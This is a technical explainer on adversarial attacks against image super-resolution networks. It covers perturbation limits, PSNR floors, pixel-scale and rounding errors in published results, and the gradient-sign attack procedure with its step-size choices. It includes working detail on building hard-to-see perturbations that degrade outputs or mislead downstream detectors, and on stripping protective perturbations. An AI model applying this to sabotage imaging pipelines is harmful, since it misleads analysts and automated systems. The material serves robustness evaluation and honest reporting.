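# Keeping adversarial perturbations invisible in low-resolution images: distortion limits, perceptual measures and human tests in attacks on super-resolution

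## Super-resolution and the perturbations that disturb it

Super-resolution turns a small image, called the low-resolution (LR) image, into a larger, more detailed one, called the super-resolved (SR) output. People use it in surveillance, medical imaging and remote sensing, where cost or hardware often limits how many pixels a camera or scanner can capture.

Ordinary photo software enlarges an image by interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels around it and gives a soft result. A super-resolution model is a neural network that has learned, from small and large versions of many pictures, what fine detail usually goes with a given coarse pattern. The learned detail makes the output sharp but also fragile. A change of a few brightness steps in the low-resolution image, small enough for a viewer to overlook, can cover the output with texture that was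 never in the scene.

### Sixteen pixels from one

At a scale factor of 4, the SR output has four times as many pixels along each side as the input, or sixteen times as many in total. A 120 × 80 pixel preview becomes a 480 × 320 image. With three colour values per pixel, the model has to produce 460,800 values from 28,800.

Enlarging images by a factor of 4 is a standard test of super-resolution. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at this factor with 31 valid entries. The organisers shrank high-quality photographs by bicubic interpolation, a common weighted-average method, and scored the entries against the originals.

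Shrinking an image destroys information. In the simplest version, which *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) applies to medical images, each LR pixel is the average of a 4 × 4 block in the large image. If that average is 120, the block could have been a flat grey of 120, half 100 and half 140 with a sharp edge down the middle, or a fine checkerboard of the same two greys. All three blocks produce the same LR pixel.

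*Fidelity-Naturalness Evaluation of Single Image Super Resolution* (2015) calculates how many large images, on average, shrink to the same small one. The number is 256^(N−n), where N is the number of pixels in the large image, n is the number in the small one, and each pixel can take 256 values. For a single 4 × 4 block shrunk to one pixel, that is 256^15, or about 10^36.

Nearly all the large images that shrink to a given LR image look like noise, but many realistic ones remain. Bahat and Michaeli (2019), in *Explorable Super Resolution*, write the shrinking as y = Hx, where x is the unknown large image, y the LR image and H the shrinking operation. This system has far fewer equations than unknowns, so many changes to x leave y exactly as it was. They built an editing tool that searches among the solutions and tried it on a small picture of a licence plate whose middle digit was a 1. A well-known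 super-resolution model produced something that a reader would probably take for a 0. When Bahat and Michaeli steered their tool towards 0, 1 and 8, it produced each digit with only minor flaws, so the LR image did not determine which digit was correct.

### Scoring an output: PSNR

The usual measure of how close two images are is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For 8-bit images, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, the formula is

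$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error: subtract one image from the other value by value, square the differences and average them. Take four grey values, 100, 120, 140 and 160, and change them to 102, 118, 142 and 158. Every difference is 2 levels (a level is one step of the 8-bit scale), every square is 4, and so the mean is 4. Dividing 65,025 by 4 gives 16,256, and the PSNR is 42.1 dB. Doubling the differences to 4 levels lowers it by 6 dB, to 36.1. Moving one of the four values by 4 levels and leaving the other three alone gives 42.1 dB again, because the average keeps no record of where the change fell.

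### The models that recur

*Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* (Lim, Son and colleagues, 2017) introduced EDSR, the standard example of a model trained for pixel accuracy. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the SR output and the true large image. On Set5, a test set of five pictures, EDSR reached 32.46 dB at factor 4, against 28.42 dB for bicubic interpolation. RCAN, described in *Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Residual Channel Attention Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018), has the same training objective and a much deeper network, with more than 400 layers.

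High scores of this kind come with blur. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain why in *PULSE*. For a model trained on squared error, the best possible output is the weighted average of all the realistic large images that shrink to the given LR image. Averaging a thousand plausible arrangements of grass blades, for example, gives a green smear. Training on absolute differences has much the same effect.

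*ESRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) starts from a network trained for pixel accuracy and trains it further against a discriminator, a second network that learns to predict whether a real photograph looks more realistic than a generated one. This further training produces crisp texture but lowers PSNR somewhat. The same architecture trained without the discriminator, called RRDB, is a useful control, because any difference in fragility between the two must come from the training.

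EDSR, RCAN and ESRGAN each need a separately trained model for each scale factor, but LIIF uses one model for all of them. Chen, Liu and Wang introduced it in *Learning Continuous Image Representation with Local Implicit Image Function* (2020). LIIF converts the LR image into a grid of feature vectors, and a small trained network then predicts the colour at any position from its coordinates and the nearby features. Because positions are continuous, the output can have any number of pixels. They trained LIIF on factors from 1 to 4 and showed enlargements up to 30, though at 30 the best version beat bicubic interpolation by only 1 dB.

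In the 2026 competition, pre-trained transformer networks dominated the PSNR ranking, and diffusion-based image generators had become a key ingredient for realism. The team that came second for realism had a PSNR of only 25.61 dB and finished 25th for fidelity. The attack experiments below used older models from the EDSR, ESRGAN and LIIF families, so their figures may not carry over to diffusion models.

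### The perturbation and its two aims

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to super-resolution in *When deep fool meets deep prior*. They altered the low-resolution image so that the super-resolved output would mislead the next program to process it, and they designed separate attacks on style transfer, image classification and automatic captioning. The super-resolution step concealed the attack, and the low-resolution image itself remained largely usable.

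A year later Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, aimed to distort the enlarged image itself. Given a clean LR image x and a model f, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x) as large as possible without changing any colour value in x by more than a limit, ε (α in the paper). A limit of 8/255 means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 levels. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradients. These give the effect of each input value on the output error, so the attacker can adjust the perturbation step by step in the direction that increases this error most.

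A successful attack leaves the LR image looking unchanged, so the PSNR between the clean and changed LR images (the input PSNR) should be high. It also badly degrades the SR output, so the PSNR between the two SR outputs (the output PSNR) should be low. For EDSR on Set5, with a limit of 8/255, Choi and colleagues measured 41.37 dB at the input and 17.05 dB at the output. These values correspond to a typical error of about 2 levels in the LR image and about 36 in the SR output.

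The 17.05 dB measures EDSR's output against its own output on the clean image, whereas the 32.46 dB quoted earlier measures EDSR's output against the true photograph, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Bicubic interpolation, which Choi and colleagues ran as a reference, held up far better than any of the eight neural networks, so enlarging alone does not cause the damage. Training also affects how vulnerable a network is. On BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, attacks under the same perturbation limit reduced RRDB to 14.59 dB and ESRGAN, the same architecture trained with a discriminator, to 9.57 dB. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the sharp textures such training encourages, which lead the network to amplify a faint irregularity into a pattern.

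Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, where an attack either changes the label or fails, so the attacker can count successes. This does not carry over to super-resolution, because the model returns an image and damage to an image comes in degrees. No particular decibel value marks the point at which an attack has worked. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a review that found just three papers on attacking super-resolution, reports that those papers tested success only with distance measures.

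Attacks on SR are also harder to hide than attacks on classifiers, because anyone who opens a ruined output can see the damage, while a wrong label looks like any other label. Choi and colleagues describe fingerprint-like patterns across the picture. Even when the perturbation is invisible in the input, the output reveals that something is wrong unless the attacker aims for a particular false picture instead of general damage. Choi and colleagues managed this in a few demonstrations. With a limit of 16/255, they made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a score card into 89, and all 20 people they asked read it as 89. A similar attempt on another model, to close a man's eyes in a video frame, convinced 10 of 20 people.

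### Who looks at the LR image

All of this assumes that someone might look at the low-resolution image and object, which is often true but depends on the setting. A claim of invisibility means little unless we know who the viewer is.

An analyst is one person who might notice the perturbation. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists remote sensing, disaster impact analysis and the identification of people at a distance among the uses of super-resolution. Someone who works with satellite tiles or surveillance frames may well open the low-resolution (LR) image, especially if the enlarged one looks odd, and visible speckle would reveal the attack. But the analyst has no clean copy for comparison, so a perturbation that would show up in a careful side-by-side check could still go unnoticed.

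An automatic pipeline may have no human viewer. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) treats super-resolution as preprocessing for programs that detect or classify objects. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much perturbed LR images harm such programs. When the images were enlarged with LIIF, average text recognition accuracy was 43.4% for clean images and 26.4% for perturbed ones. Face detection accuracy fell from 77% to 20%.

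An attacker gains very little from an invisible perturbation if nobody looks at the image. A tester still needs some limit on the perturbation, because an attacker who could change every pixel freely could substitute another picture, which would reveal nothing about the model. The limit then serves to measure how sensitive the model is, and it does not matter whether a person could see a change of 8 levels.

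Some attacks leave the LR image unchanged. Reference-based super-resolution uses a second photograph as a guide, and *RefSR-Adv* (2026) perturbs that photograph. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) builds the attack into the weights during training, so that the model produces images that look good but cause a later program to misidentify a chosen class of object. Inspecting the LR image cannot reveal this second attack, and an invisibility limit does not apply because the input contains no perturbation.

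### Protecting previews

Huang and colleagues propose that image owners use the attack to protect their pictures. Image markets and publishers often show only a low-resolution preview until someone pays, and streaming services do something similar. If the owner adds a perturbation to the preview, anyone who enlarges it with a super-resolution model gets a distorted copy. The owner has an especially strong reason to keep the perturbation invisible, because website visitors use the preview to decide whether to buy the picture.

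The perturbation probably would not protect much. The owner must compute it against a chosen model, and the copier can use a different one. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations against LIIF and tried them on four related models. At factor 4, the output PSNR was 16.62 dB on LIIF and between 23 and 27 dB on the others, so the perturbations did much less damage there. Their method also does not apply to models built for one fixed factor, such as EDSR. The copier can even wait for a model released after the preview goes online, when the owner has already settled on a perturbation.

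Some artists add perturbations to their pictures to stop image generators from imitating their style, but this protection can be removed. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that enlarging such pictures with a super-resolution model left the protection roughly intact, but that adding random noise first and then enlarging removed both the noise and the protection. Those perturbations targeted image generators rather than super-resolution models, so the result bears only indirectly on previews. Still, the method is simple, and anyone copying previews would already want to enlarge them.

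Resizing can also weaken a perturbation. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), on protecting pictures against malicious editing, points out that a perturbation computed at one resolution depends on the editor working at that resolution. Choi and colleagues had already found that very slight resizing weakens an attack on super-resolution. They shrank the perturbed LR image by a single pixel, enlarged it to its original size and gave it to EDSR, and the output PSNR rose from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. That is still a typical error of about 14 levels, so the copy would be damaged, though much less than the owner intended.

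## Setting a limit on pixel changes

The usual rules for limiting a perturbation treat an image as a list of numbers. A 120 × 80 pixel LR image has 28,800 values, and the perturbation is a list of the same length that gives the change to each value.

### Largest change, total length, number of changes

Researchers measure the size of that second list in three common ways. L-infinity (L∞) is the largest single change. L2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root. L0 is the number of values that changed at all. For a perturbation δ with N values,

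$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$$

Brightening the whole 120 × 80 image by one level gives an L∞ of 1 level, an L2 of about 170 levels (√28,800) and an L0 of 28,800.

With an L∞ limit of 8 levels, the attacker can change all 28,800 values at once, raising or lowering each by no more than that amount.

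An L2 limit restricts the total size of a perturbation but not how it is distributed across the image. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 1,358 levels. The same limit would allow changes of 78 levels throughout a 10 × 10 pixel patch, with the rest of the image untouched, or turning nine black pixels white. PSNR is nearly the same in all three cases, because it depends on MSE, which is the squared L2 norm divided by N.

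The same L2 limit allows a larger change per pixel in a small image than in a large one, if the change is spread evenly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found no published L2 limit for invisibility and settled on 6 by trial, for 32 × 32 pixel images with values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 28 levels on the 0–255 scale in a 32 × 32 image and by about 9 in a 120 × 80 image.

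With an L0 limit of 1%, or 288 values, the attacker can repaint 96 whole pixels in any colours but cannot brighten the whole picture by even one level. Some papers count changed pixels and others count changed values, and the two counts can differ by a factor of 3. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, contrast their method, which makes small changes anywhere in the picture, with an attack on face recognition that made large colour changes only to the frames of a pair of glasses.

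A small value on any of these measures does not guarantee that two images look alike. Sharif and colleagues made two sets of pictures under the same L∞ limit of 0.1, about 25 levels, adjusting one set to have high structural similarity to the originals and the other to have low. People named the object correctly in 91% of the clean pictures, 79% of the high-similarity set and 36% of the low-similarity set. This limit is about three times as large as 8 levels, so the result does not show that 8 is too loose, but it does show that pictures within the same limit can differ greatly in how easily people recognize them.

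Images can also look similar when the measured distortion is large. Other researchers slightly shifted and rotated two thumbnails. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 87% of the full range, but the pictures still looked much the same. An L∞ limit excludes such changes, so a model that withstands every perturbation within the limit may still fail on a harmless shift.

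### Where 8/255 came from

The L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value separately, comes from research on classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases it on how computers store pictures. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than one level, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than one level.

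They also explained why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. In an image with 28,800 values, changing each value by one level raises the sum by 113 times the average weight size, although no input moves by more than 0.4% of its range. The effect grows with the number of values in the image, while the L∞ size of the change stays at one level.

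This argument supports a limit below one level but gives no reason for a limit of 8 levels. Attacks on classifiers could justify larger limits by requiring that a person still give the picture the same label. On a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 of the pixel range, or 64 levels, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. Attacks on super-resolution need a stricter standard because the LR image should look unchanged.

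Kurakin and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 128 levels on 50,000 photographs. They kept their later experiments to 16 or below because such perturbations are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and because the attacks already succeeded often enough at those limits. Their judgement about appearance covers every limit up to 16 and does not single out a smaller one.

Choi and colleagues adapted their attack on super-resolution from that paper's step-by-step method and kept its L∞ limit. They said the limit was meant to prevent noticeable changes, tested values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels, and used 8 for many of their examples. Huang and colleagues later justified 8/255 as "a common selection" for attacks of this type, and these papers give no other reason for the number.

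The better reasons for choosing L∞ are practical. An L∞ limit keeps its meaning when image sizes vary. By Huang and colleagues' figures, a typical LR image measures 84 × 78 pixels in Set5 and 114 × 122 in Set14. The limit also suits the attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the full limit in the direction of the gradient's sign. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

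### The lowest PSNR a limit allows

An L∞ limit also sets a floor under the input PSNR. If no value moves by more than k levels, no squared difference exceeds k², and neither does their mean. Putting the worst case, MSE = k², into the PSNR formula gives

$$\text{PSNR} \;\ge\; 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{k^2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{k}$$

Each doubling of the limit lowers the floor by 6.02 dB.

| Limit (levels) | Lowest possible input PSNR (dB) |
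|---|---|
| 1 | 48.13 |
| 2 | 42.11 |
| 4 | 36.09 |
| 8 | 30.07 |
| 16 | 24.05 |
| 32 | 18.03 |

An attack reaches the PSNR floor only if every value changes by the full limit, and in practice many values change by less. Choi and colleagues' attack on EDSR took 50 steps of 0.16 levels each, so a value reached the limit of 8 only if its gradient had the same sign at every step. Their input PSNR was 41.37 dB, more than 11 dB above the floor.

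Both Choi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues treat images with a PSNR above 30 dB as visually identical. Whether or not they are right, a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 8 levels always has a PSNR above 30 dB, however conspicuous it is. With a limit of 9 levels, the PSNR can fall to 29.05 dB. A paper that reports "8/255" therefore adds no further evidence by also reporting "above 30 dB".

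Readers can also use the floor to check published results. If a paper reports an input PSNR below the floor for its stated limit, either the limit or the measurement is wrong.

### When 8/255 means 4 levels

Models do not all take pixel values on the same scale. Some want values from 0 to 255, some from 0 to 1 and some from −1 to 1, and the software converts each image before the model receives it. An attack usually works on the converted values, so the limit must be on that scale too. For a scale running from a to b, the limit in levels is

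$$k = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{255}{b - a}$$

An ε of 8/255 equals 8 levels of an 8-bit image if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. It equals 4 levels if they are scaled from −1 to 1, because that range is twice as wide, and only about 0.03 levels if they run from 0 to 255.

Different versions of the same model can use different pixel scales. One EDSR configuration file that a user uploaded to Hugging Face sets the range to 255, while *Migration of Model Settings*, a documentation page for the image-processing toolbox MMEditing, sets up EDSR with pixel values divided by 255. Moving an attack from one version to the other without rescaling ε changes the limit by a factor of 255. An error that large is much easier to notice than a factor of 2, because the attack either does nothing or wrecks the input.

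This sort of confusion goes back to the field's early papers. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper used an ε of 0.007. That would be 1.8 levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but they explain that it equals one level after the conversion their classifier used. Their limit of 0.1 for small colour photographs also applied to preprocessed images. Sharif and colleagues cite that limit as the precedent for their own 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two limits probably differ.

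Some classifiers divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation σ. *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) points out that a change of one pixel level then becomes 1/σ, which differs between channels. If σ were 60 levels for red and 50 for blue, a limit of 0.1 on the converted scale would allow 6 levels of red and 5 of blue.

Huang and colleagues' perturbation limit for LIIF seems to be off by a factor of 2. They write that LIIF's implementation uses values from −1 to 1, and their update rule clips the image to that range and the perturbation to ±ε. *Local Super-Resolution Transforms for Low-Resolution Images*, a hobbyist's project page by Cao_Chao, lists LIIF settings consistent with this range. They subtract 0.5 from each value and divide by 0.5, so 0 becomes −1 and 1 stays 1. If Huang and colleagues used ε = 8/255 in their update rule without rescaling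 it, the real limit for LIIF was 4 levels instead of 8.

Their measurements on BSD100 agree with this interpretation. The table compares the input PSNR they reported for LIIF with the floor under each interpretation, in dB.

| Stated limit | Floor if values run from 0 to 1 | Floor if values run from −1 to 1 | Reported by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48.13 | 54.15 | 54.75 |
| 2/255 | 42.11 | 48.13 | 49.15 |
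| 4/255 | 36.09 | 42.11 | 43.77 |
| 8/255 | 30.07 | 36.09 | 38.36 |
| 16/255 | 24.05 | 30.07 | 32.52 |

The reported figures are 0.6 to 2.5 dB above the floor for a scale from −1 to 1. They are also possible on a scale from 0 to 1, since pixel changes can be smaller than the limit, but the attack would then have left more than half of its allowance unused at every setting.

In a more informative side experiment, Huang and colleagues moved each pixel value by the full limit at every step, so a value could finish only at its original level or at the limit above or below it. A value at its original level always moves to the limit on the next step, and a value at the limit returns to its original level if the gradient has changed direction. If the direction changes half the time, two thirds of the values finish at the limit. The input PSNR would then be about 37.9 dB for a limit of 4 levels and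 31.8 dB for a limit of 8. They reported 37.69 dB, which is close to the estimate for 4 levels.

The figures for CiaoSR, another model that handles any scale factor, suggest a limit of 8 levels rather than 4. On Set5, with the same stated limit of 8/255, the input PSNR was 37.87 dB for LIIF and 32.44 dB for CiaoSR. A limit of 4 levels keeps PSNR at or above 36.09 dB, so the CiaoSR figure requires a larger limit, and 8 levels would allow it. The typical change was 3.3 levels for LIIF, or 81% of 4, and 6.1 levels for CiaoSR, or 76% of 8. Across the four test sets, the input PSNR for CiaoSR was 5.3 to 5.6 dB lower than for LIIF, close to the 6.02 dB drop expected from doubling the limit.

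All this is inferred from published numbers. The attack on CiaoSR could instead have come closer to the limit, and checking the code that Huang and colleagues released would settle the question. If the inference is right, the LIIF images were changed less than the paper states, which makes its claim of invisibility easier to defend for LIIF. CiaoSR would also look more fragile than it is, because its perturbation was twice as large. Raising LIIF's stated limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered its output PSNR at factor 4 by 2 dB, nearly half of the 4.3 dB gap between the two models on BSD100.

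### Rounding to 8 bits

An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole levels. Saving the image rounds each value, so a change from 100 to 100.4 is lost and a change from 100 to 100.6 becomes a full level.

For example, an attack with a limit of 2 levels might change clean values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 100.4, 118.3, 141.6 and 158.0, giving an input PSNR of 44.3 dB. Saving rounds the new values to 100, 118, 142 and 158, which removes one change, enlarges two and lowers the PSNR to 43.4 dB. The model therefore receives a different input from the one the attacker optimised, and the damage to the SR output may be smaller or, occasionally, larger.

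Rounding matters most when the limit is tight. If the limit is stated as 1/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, no value can move by more than half a level, so most changes would vanish when the image is saved. Whether changes of exactly half a level survive would depend on how the software rounds ties. The top row of Huang and colleagues' results may describe a perturbation like this, which exists only in the computer's memory.

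Choi, Kim and Lee (2020), in *SRZoo*, a collection of ready-trained models, found that the EDSR results had been computed on 8-bit images and the RCAN, ESRGAN and CARN results on fractional values. When they scored all of these models on fractional values, EDSR reached 27.73 dB, compared with a published 27.71. A difference of 0.02 dB hardly matters when ranking models in ordinary super-resolution research, but someone who tests an attack with the RCAN or ESRGAN evaluation code may never round the pixel values.

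Kurakin and colleagues avoided the difficulty by working in whole levels from the start. Their images held integers from 0 to 255, and each step of the attack moved a value by exactly one level, so saving had nothing to remove. Attacks with finer steps need some extra work at the end:

1. Round the clean LR image to whole levels before the attack. Otherwise the comparison counts the rounding of the clean image as part of the perturbation, and that alone can hold the input PSNR down to about 59 dB.
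2. Convert the attacked image back to the 0-to-255 scale and round every value to the nearest level. Some software drops the fraction when it converts to integers, which darkens the picture by about half a level on average.
3. Check the limit again. If it is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot break it. If it is not, it can: an ε of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, and a change of 2.55 rounds to 3. Rounding the limit itself down to 2 solves this.
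4. Save the picture in a lossless format such as PNG, load it again, and compute the largest change, the input PSNR and the output PSNR from the loaded file.

An attack that only works before step 4 can still reveal something about the model's sensitivity, but it does not threaten anyone who receives images as ordinary files.

### What a report must state

The pixel range needs to be stated first, because ε can't be converted to other units without it. ε is safer to give in pixel levels than as a fraction, because a reader can check levels against a saved image with any photo editor. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by Kurakin and colleagues, always gives ε in pixel values from 0 to 255. Symbols also need definitions, since Choi and colleagues use α for the limit and Kurakin and colleagues use it for the size of one step.

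A report should also state whether its PSNR figures come from rounded files or from fractional values in memory. If it gives the pixel range and the limit in levels, and uses a rounded file, anyone can recompute the PSNR floor and check whether the input PSNR is possible.

Finally, the report should specify whether the limit applies to each colour channel separately. It usually does, as in Kurakin and colleagues' formula, which clips red, green and blue one by one. Under a limit of 8 levels per channel, a mid-grey pixel can become any of 17³ (4,913) colours. Raising all three channels by 8 makes it a slightly lighter grey. Raising red and blue by 8 and lowering green by 8 tints it magenta, but both changes have the same L∞, L2 and L0.

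## Finding the most damaging perturbation within the limit

Under a limit of 8 levels, each of the 28,800 values in a 120 × 80 image can take up to 17 different whole levels. The number of possible perturbations has more than 35,000 digits, too many to try, so an attacker searches using the model's gradients. A better search may always find a more damaging perturbation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) make this point about classifiers in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*: attacks can show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust. Likewise, the output PSNR that an attack on a super-resolution model reaches is only an upper bound on the PSNR under the worst perturbation.

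The search method also affects visibility, because two searches under the same limit can use very different shares of it.

### The attack of Choi and colleagues

The attacker first runs the model f on the clean LR image x₀ and keeps the output. For any changed image x, the loss is the L2 distance between the two outputs:

$$L(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert_2$$

PSNR depends on the same squared differences, so raising this loss is the same thing as lowering the output PSNR. Choi and colleagues then repeat one update T times:

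$$\tilde{x}_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\!\left(x_n + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x_n)\right)$$

$$x_{n+1} = x_0 + \mathrm{clip}_{-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon}\!\left(\tilde{x}_{n+1} - x_0\right)$$

In words, each round goes like this:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value, how the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
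3. Keep only the sign of each gradient and move every value by ε/T in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the valid range, since a pixel cannot be blacker than 0 or whiter than 1.
5. Pull back any value that now differs from the clean image by more than ε.

Keeping only the sign of the gradient moves a value with a large effect on the output exactly as far as one with almost none. Moving these less important values uses up none of an L∞ limit, which restricts only the largest change, but it makes the perturbation easier to see while adding little to the damage.

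The formulas above start at the clean image, where the two outputs are identical, the loss is zero, and the gradient gives no direction. A working program therefore needs a small change to the image to get started. *RefSR-Adv*, the attack on reference photographs, uses the same loss and starts from uniform random noise between −ε and ε. With a limit of 8 levels, this noise has a typical size of 4.6 levels, which puts the input PSNR at about 34.8 dB before the search begins. The finished perturbations on one of its test sets measured 35.7 to 37.0 dB, so the starting noise may account for much of their size. Noise of up to half a level would also give the gradient a direction and would add almost no distortion, at about 59 dB.

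### Three values worked by hand

For example, with a limit of 8 levels and four rounds, each step is 2 levels. Three colour values start at 100, 253 and 60. Suppose the output error grows as the first value rises to 103 and shrinks beyond that, while raising either of the other two always increases the error.

| After round | Starts at 100 | Starts at 253 | Starts at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 255 | 62 |
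| 2 | 104 | 255 | 64 |
| 3 | 102 | 255 | 66 |
| 4 | 104 | 255 | 68 |

The value that started at 100 overshoots 103 in round 2, so its gradient changes sign and it steps back. It then alternates between 102 and 104 until the attack ends. The value that started at 253 reaches white after one step and stays there. Only the value that started at 60, whose gradient never changes sign, changes by the full amount the limit allows.

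When the attack takes T steps of ε/T from the clean image, clipping to the limit has no effect, because the steps add up to exactly ε and no value can move further than that. Clipping matters when the steps are larger or the start is random.

### Eight models, three test sets

Choi and colleagues ran this attack on eight networks at factor 4, using the weights that the networks' creators had released. The networks ranged in size from CARN-M, which was designed for phones and has 0.3 million parameters, to EDSR, which has 43.1 million. The test images came from Set5, BSD100 and Set14, a set of 14 images. Each attack ran for 50 rounds, with limits from 1 to 32 levels, and the results are average PSNRs for each set.

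The EDSR figures quoted earlier, 41.37 dB at the input and 17.05 dB at the output, are Set5 averages at a limit of 8 levels. The next table gives the output PSNR and the corresponding root-mean-square error for all eight networks on BSD100 at the same limit.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Output PSNR (dB) | Typical output error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 26.66 | 12 |
| CARN | 1.1 | 19.40 | 27 |
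| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 19.19 | 28 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 15.02 | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 15.89 | 41 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 14.59 | 47 |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 9.57 | 85 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 16.14 | 40 |

Larger networks tend to degrade more under attack, but size is not the only factor, since four models did worse than EDSR, which has by far the most parameters. 4PP-EUSR did worse than the larger RCAN, perhaps because, like ESRGAN, it was trained against a discriminator.

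The damage comes almost entirely from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested plain random noise within the same limit on 16 image-to-image networks, including EDSR. The noise degraded input and output about equally. At 8 levels, such noise is more than twice as large as the perturbation that severely degraded EDSR's output.

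### Why most of the limit goes unused

The typical change in EDSR's input was 2.2 levels, and the limit allowed 8. An input value reaches the limit only if all 50 steps, of 0.16 levels each, go in the same direction. If each step's direction were random, the steps would mostly cancel and the typical change would be √50 × 0.16, or about 1.1 levels. The measured 2.2 levels equals about 14 net steps, as when 32 steps go one way and 18 go the other.

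Reversals are likely caused by overshooting, as with the value that moved back and forth around 103, and by changing every value at once. The gradient for one pixel is accurate only while its neighbours stay the same, and by the next round they have all changed too.

Doldo and colleagues studied fixed-size sign steps in attacks on classifiers. The search often returned to an image it had already visited, after which it could only repeat the same loop. In the simplest loop, one value stays at the limit while another jumps back and forth across its best position. Stopping the attack as soon as an image recurred saved up to 96% of the computation and gave identical results. They saw these loops only at the edge of the permitted region. The EDSR perturbation is mostly well inside that edge, so exact loops probably explain little of it, but individual values can reverse without the whole image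 repeating.

How much of the limit an attack uses also varies between models. According to *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a more robust model should receive a larger perturbation, and so have a lower input PSNR, than a fragile one under the same limit. The step size is the same for every model, so any such difference must come mainly from how consistently the gradients keep their signs from step to step.

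With a limit of 8 levels, the attack on EDSR typically changed the input by about 2 levels, so if the perturbation looks invisible, that is evidence only about changes of that size. The attack on CiaoSR had the same stated limit but a different step rule, and it typically changed the input by about 6 levels.

Larger steps are the obvious way to use more of the limit. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left perturbations of classifier inputs far below their limit, and proposes a rule based on treating each value as a random walk:

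$$\text{step} \approx \frac{2\varepsilon}{z\sqrt{T}}$$

Here z is a number from the normal distribution that grows very slowly with the number of values in the image, and is about 4 for 28,800 values. For a limit of 8 levels and 50 rounds, the step is 0.57 levels instead of 0.16. The paper acknowledges that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false and offers the rule only as a rough guide. Even if the sign of each step were random, steps of this size would typically change a value by about 4 levels, so the rule lets the attack search further but makes the perturbation more visible.

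### The size of each step

Huang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for super-resolution. They attacked LIIF on BSD100 with three step sizes: a constant ε/T, a constant ε, and ε/t, where t is the round number. With ε/t, the first step is the whole limit, the second is half of it, and later steps keep shrinking.

| Step | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR, factor 4 (dB) | Output PSNR, factor 8 (dB) |
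|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 38.91 | 22.68 | 22.87 |
| ε | 37.69 | 25.31 | 25.22 |
| ε/t | 38.36 | 16.62 | 17.07 |

The three attacks have input PSNRs within 1.3 dB of each other, which corresponds to typical changes of 2.9 to 3.3 levels. At factor 8, their typical output errors are 18, 14 and 36 levels. Steps of ε changed the LR image the most but did the least damage, so ranking the attacks by input PSNR alone would give the wrong order.

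The value that started at 100, and does the most damage at 103, helps to explain this. With steps of 8 levels it goes to 108, 100, 108 and 100, so after four rounds it is back where it started. With steps of 8/t it goes to 108, 104, 101.3 and 103.3, ending close to 103.

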